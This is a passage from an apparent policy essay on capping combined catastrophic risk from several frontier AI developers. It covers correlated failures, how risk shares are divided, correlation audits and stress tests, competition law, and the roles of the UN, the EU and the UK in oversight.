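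Taking correlation into account would create a perverse incentive. If all five developers always fail together, the regulator could allow each the full 1 percent, because their joint failure counts only once. Developers could get a limit five times as loose by all adopting the same base model and safeguards. The expected number of failures would rise from 0.01 to 0.05 per year, and the chance that all five fail would rise from less than one in a trillion to one in a hundred.

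The regulator could instead allow each developer a 0.2 percent annual risk of failure, however correlated the failures are. But with perfect correlation, all five developers would still fail together about once in 500 years, so limiting joint failures requires a separate rule.

Suppose the regulator also limits the chance that three or more of the five developers fail to at most 0.01 percent per year. The table shows the highest risk each developer may have under either rule, depending on what share of that risk comes from a common cause that makes all five fail.

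| Share from a common cause | Limit on any failure (1%) | Joint-failure limit (0.01%) | Risk allowed under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 2.2% | 0.20% |
| A tenth | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Half | 0.33% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| All | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

When both rules apply, developers with more similar systems must make them safer, which gives developers a reason to build different systems. The joint-failure limit is the stricter of the two when the common cause accounts for more than about 5 percent of each developer's risk. In Chen's tests, every other model also failed on a fifth to two fifths of the items that the best model got wrong. These results don't measure severe risk, but they suggest that the common cause could easily account for more than 5 percent of it.

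The gap between the limit on any failure and the limit on joint failure should depend on how much worse a joint failure would be than a single one. The limit on any failure is enough for an engineered pandemic, but the limit on joint failure matters more for attacks on hospitals or power grids.

### Equal, proportional and tradable shares

Developers differ in size, so the total allowed risk need not be divided equally among them. Suppose five developers have 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of all use, and their individual risks are allowed to add up to at most 1 percentage point.

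| Rule | Each developer's share | When a sixth developer enters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.20 points each | Everyone's share falls to 0.17 points |
| Shares by use | From 0.40 down to 0.05 points | The newcomer has no users, so it gets nothing |
| Tradable shares | Whatever each developer holds after trading | The newcomer must buy a share from a competitor |

Dividing the allowance equally is simplest, but if a sixth developer arrived, each of the existing five would have to cut its risk by a sixth, even though its own systems hadn't changed. That would give them another reason to lobby against new competitors. A regulator could avoid this by keeping some of the allowance in reserve. If it gave the five developers 0.16 points each, it could give a newcomer the same amount without reducing their shares.

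Dividing a system-wide risk target among developers by how much their models are used suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as dangerous medical advice, but not the theft of a model's weights, which is as dangerous at a company with few customers as at one with many. It also requires usage data that may not exist. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers may not know what happens to their models downstream, especially if they publish the weights.

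Shares by capability have a different problem. If more capable models earned a larger share, companies would gain permission to take risks by building more dangerous systems. Mehta's proposal works the other way, with requirements that become stricter as a model's possible impact grows. Mehta measures the impact of a model *m* by its "effective compute-at-risk":

$$\text{ECAR}(m) = C(m) \cdot A(m) \cdot R(m)$$

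Here *C* is the effective computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems. This makes models easy to compare but works badly for a system-wide total. If every model's reach doubled, each would keep the same *R*, although the industry could do about twice as much damage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also finds that training compute predicts risk poorly, because it doesn't reflect how companies distribute a model or how people adopt it.

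With tradable shares, a company that could cheaply lower its risk from 0.2 to 0.1 points would sell the difference to a company for which safety is more expensive. Power plants reduced sulfur dioxide pollution at a lower cost by trading permits in this way. But an instrument in a chimney can measure sulfur dioxide, whereas a company selling risk permits would estimate its own risk and profit from underestimating it. Large companies could also refuse to sell to newcomers. A trade can also leave the sum unchanged while making joint failure more likely, for instance if the buyer uses its extra allowance to replace an unusual safeguard with one that every other company has.

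At first, it would probably be best to divide the system-wide risk target equally among developers, with a share reserved for newcomers, at least for risks that exist wherever someone keeps a capable model. For accidents, regulators could base each developer's share on how much its models are used. Trading shares would have to wait until outsiders can check the risk estimates.

### Measuring what developers have in common

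The joint-failure limit works only if someone can estimate how much risk developers share. After their trading experiment, Ross and colleagues called for "population-level correlation audits" alongside tests of individual models. They don't say who should conduct the audits or what result would be unacceptable, but an auditor could use their experiment's method.

Ross and colleagues also distinguish two sources of correlation: a shared model family and a shared environment, such as the same false news. Using several model families removes only the first. An audit should therefore include cases where every system receives the same misleading information. All their evidence comes from simulated markets, so the method would need testing in other settings.

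Safeguards allow a simpler audit, in which an evaluator tries the same attacks on every developer's complete system. Suppose the evaluator tries 10,000 attacks, and each of five systems fails on 100 of them. If the failures were independent, probably no attack would defeat three or more systems. If 20 attacks defeat all five, then all five share a fifth of each developer's failures. If no attack defeats all five, the true rate of shared failure could still be about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95 percent interval), or 3 percent of each developer's failures. A test of this size is therefore barely large enough to show that the shared portion is below 5 percent, the point at which the joint-failure limit becomes the binding one.

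Such an audit estimates what share of failures developers have in common without estimating how likely a catastrophe is, which avoids part of the measurement problem. But the reliability of the result depends on the choice of attacks. Real attackers don't choose attacks at random, and the common share among severe failures could be higher or lower than among test failures.

Mehta proposes continuously monitoring what developers share: base models, training data, cloud providers, evaluation suites, software tools and employees who move between companies. A warning would go out if the same kind of jailbreak worked on models from two or more developers within a reporting period, or if several developers crossed a dangerous-capability threshold at about the same time. No single company could see such a pattern. Mehta concedes that the necessary measurements don't exist yet, and that banks had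 to report data for decades before regulators could measure the connections between them.

Industry-wide stress tests are another option. Mehta suggests exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. Scenarios could include an insider stealing a model, someone tampering with training software used by several companies, or sudden capability gains at several companies at once. Organizers would measure how quickly participants recognized and contained the problem. Nagaraj and Lee's reverse stress tests could supply further scenarios.

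Like bank stress tests, these exercises are most informative if every developer faces the same scenario at the same time. For example, the organizers could give all five developers the same new jailbreak on the same morning and record when each blocks it. A developer tested alone might do well because it can call in outside experts, but a simultaneous test would show whether all five rely on the same experts.

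### Trade secrets and competition law

Companies may refuse to share the data such audits need. Mehta's reporting form covers evidence about capabilities and security, but not model weights, user data or commercially sensitive details. An evaluator could also run the tests itself and publish only the number of attacks that defeated several systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists a more ambitious solution as a research priority: hardware that would let companies prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing proprietary information.

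The contributors say competitors may benefit from cooperating on risk thresholds, and compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information although they compete for the same customers. Aircraft manufacturers, however, cooperate under regulators who can ground their planes.

Competition law is a more serious obstacle to a voluntary target than to a legal one. American and European law generally prohibit competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If five AI companies privately agreed on how much risk each could take, and therefore which models each could release, they might be forming a cartel, whatever their motives. Exchanging warnings about a jailbreak is much easier to defend because it doesn't restrict output. A public authority could avoid most of the problem by setting each company's share of the risk under a law and collecting data from each company separately.

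Giving one authority so much information creates new risks. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, demand secret access to their models, or punish companies that fall out of political favor. Suggested protections include legal limits on the use of the data, judicial review, and an expiry date, so that the system ends unless lawmakers renew it. A central list of unfixed flaws would also be a valuable target for hackers.

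### When the total exceeds the limit

If one developer exceeds its share, that developer has to reduce its risk. The harder case is when the total exceeds the limit even though every developer has complied. Suppose five developers each certify an annual risk of 0.2 percent, then discover that their shared test understated it tenfold. The corrected chance of at least one failure is about 9.6 percent per year.

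Experts disagree on how strictly a company should respond when a system exceeds a risk threshold. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, participants strongly agreed that the company should examine the system further before deployment (average score 1.49). The average score for a strict rule against deploying such a system was 0.00, mainly because participants considered current risk estimates unreliable. Feasibility seems to be less of an obstacle. Raman and colleagues cite another survey, in which almost 97 percent of experts thought it technically feasible to halt a model's development or deployment immediately when it crosses a threshold.

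Shutting down all five developers' systems at once could also do harm, since hospitals may depend on them and defenders use them to stop attacks. A more practical rule would be to freeze new releases first and then repair whatever the developers share, because one repair could lower all five risks. Under a similar proposal by Mehta, requirements would normally adjust gradually to recent industry trends, but a model that crossed a declared capability threshold would face tighter controls at once. Working groups would agree in advance on emergency steps, such as cutting a system off from networks.

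Developers would also have reason to manipulate the estimates, as banks have done with their own risk models. Mehta points out that bank regulators responded with a floor, under which a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets can't go below 72.5 percent of a standard method's result. An AI regulator could likewise reject a developer's own estimate if it was far below an independent one.

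Published weights can't be recalled, so the risk they add would permanently use up part of the limit. If the limit is 1 percentage point and one open-weight model adds 0.3, only 0.7 points remain, and five developers with equal shares would get 0.14 points each instead of 0.2. A regulator would have to count this risk before publication, while the developer could still change its plans. Raman and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for models whose developers plan to publish the weights, for example halfway to the level of a human expert.

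### What existing bodies could do

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Countries could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that frontier systems need common baselines and common methods for evaluating risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Common methods would make developers' risk estimates comparable, which they must be before anyone can add them up. Neither report mentions him proposing a limit on the total risk.

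Two existing UN bodies could help, though neither can order a company to stop a release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could estimate each year how much risk developers have in common. Governments could then use the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, to discuss which harms to limit.

Two weeks before Guterres's appeal, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organization can manage all these risks alone. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The declaration contains no deadlines or common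 risk limits, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA called it toothless. The alerts could still help detect common causes, provided companies also report attacks that failed or did little damage.

National and regional regulators are better placed to act. The EU's AI Office can legally demand information from every provider of the most advanced models on the European market, so it could run the first correlation audit without a new treaty. The UK AI Security Institute already tests several companies' models and has much of the necessary expertise.

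The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that President Trump brought together leading executives in September, and they signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. A worldwide limit therefore seems unlikely soon. Mehta considers unanimity unrealistic but thinks that common minimum rules in the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do much to stop developers from moving to the places with the weakest rules.

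Partial cooperation can still reduce the total risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent risk of failure, and three of them accept a limit of 0.1 percent. The chance of at least one failure falls from 4.9 to 2.3 percent, even though the other two change nothing. The benefit is much smaller for misuse, because attackers can switch to the two developers outside the agreement. It could disappear if those two developers attracted customers by advertising weaker restrictions.

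### Simpler substitutes

Governments could adopt several useful measures without agreeing on any probability. One is a common minimum standard for all frontier developers, and Anthropic's recommendations to the whole industry could serve as a first draft. In the earlier example with four developers at 1 percent and a fifth at 10 percent, bringing the fifth down to 1 percent would reduce the chance of at least one failure from 13.5 to 4.9 percent. But total risk would still grow with the number of developers. Prescribing one technique would also make developers more alike, so the standard should specify a result, such as the share of attacks a system must block, and let companies choose the method.

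Shared incident reports would help developers repair a flaw their systems share before it caused failures everywhere. At the summit in Barbados, Guterres asked for more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Near misses are particularly useful because severe failures are too rare to reveal a pattern. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would be far too long to stop attackers from using the same jailbreak on other companies' models.

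A register of common components would list the base models, data sources, safety filters, evaluation suites and software each developer uses. Ross and colleagues mention a related idea, a legal duty to disclose a model's origins. Software companies learned the value of such lists in December 2021, when a serious flaw was discovered in Log4j, a free logging program used in a vast number of products, and many companies spent weeks finding out whether they used it. With a register, an AI regulator could warn every affected developer the same day it learned of a flaw in a popular filter or test. Regulators would still need audits, because the register would miss similarities that developers don't know about, such as traits that models acquire from overlapping training data.
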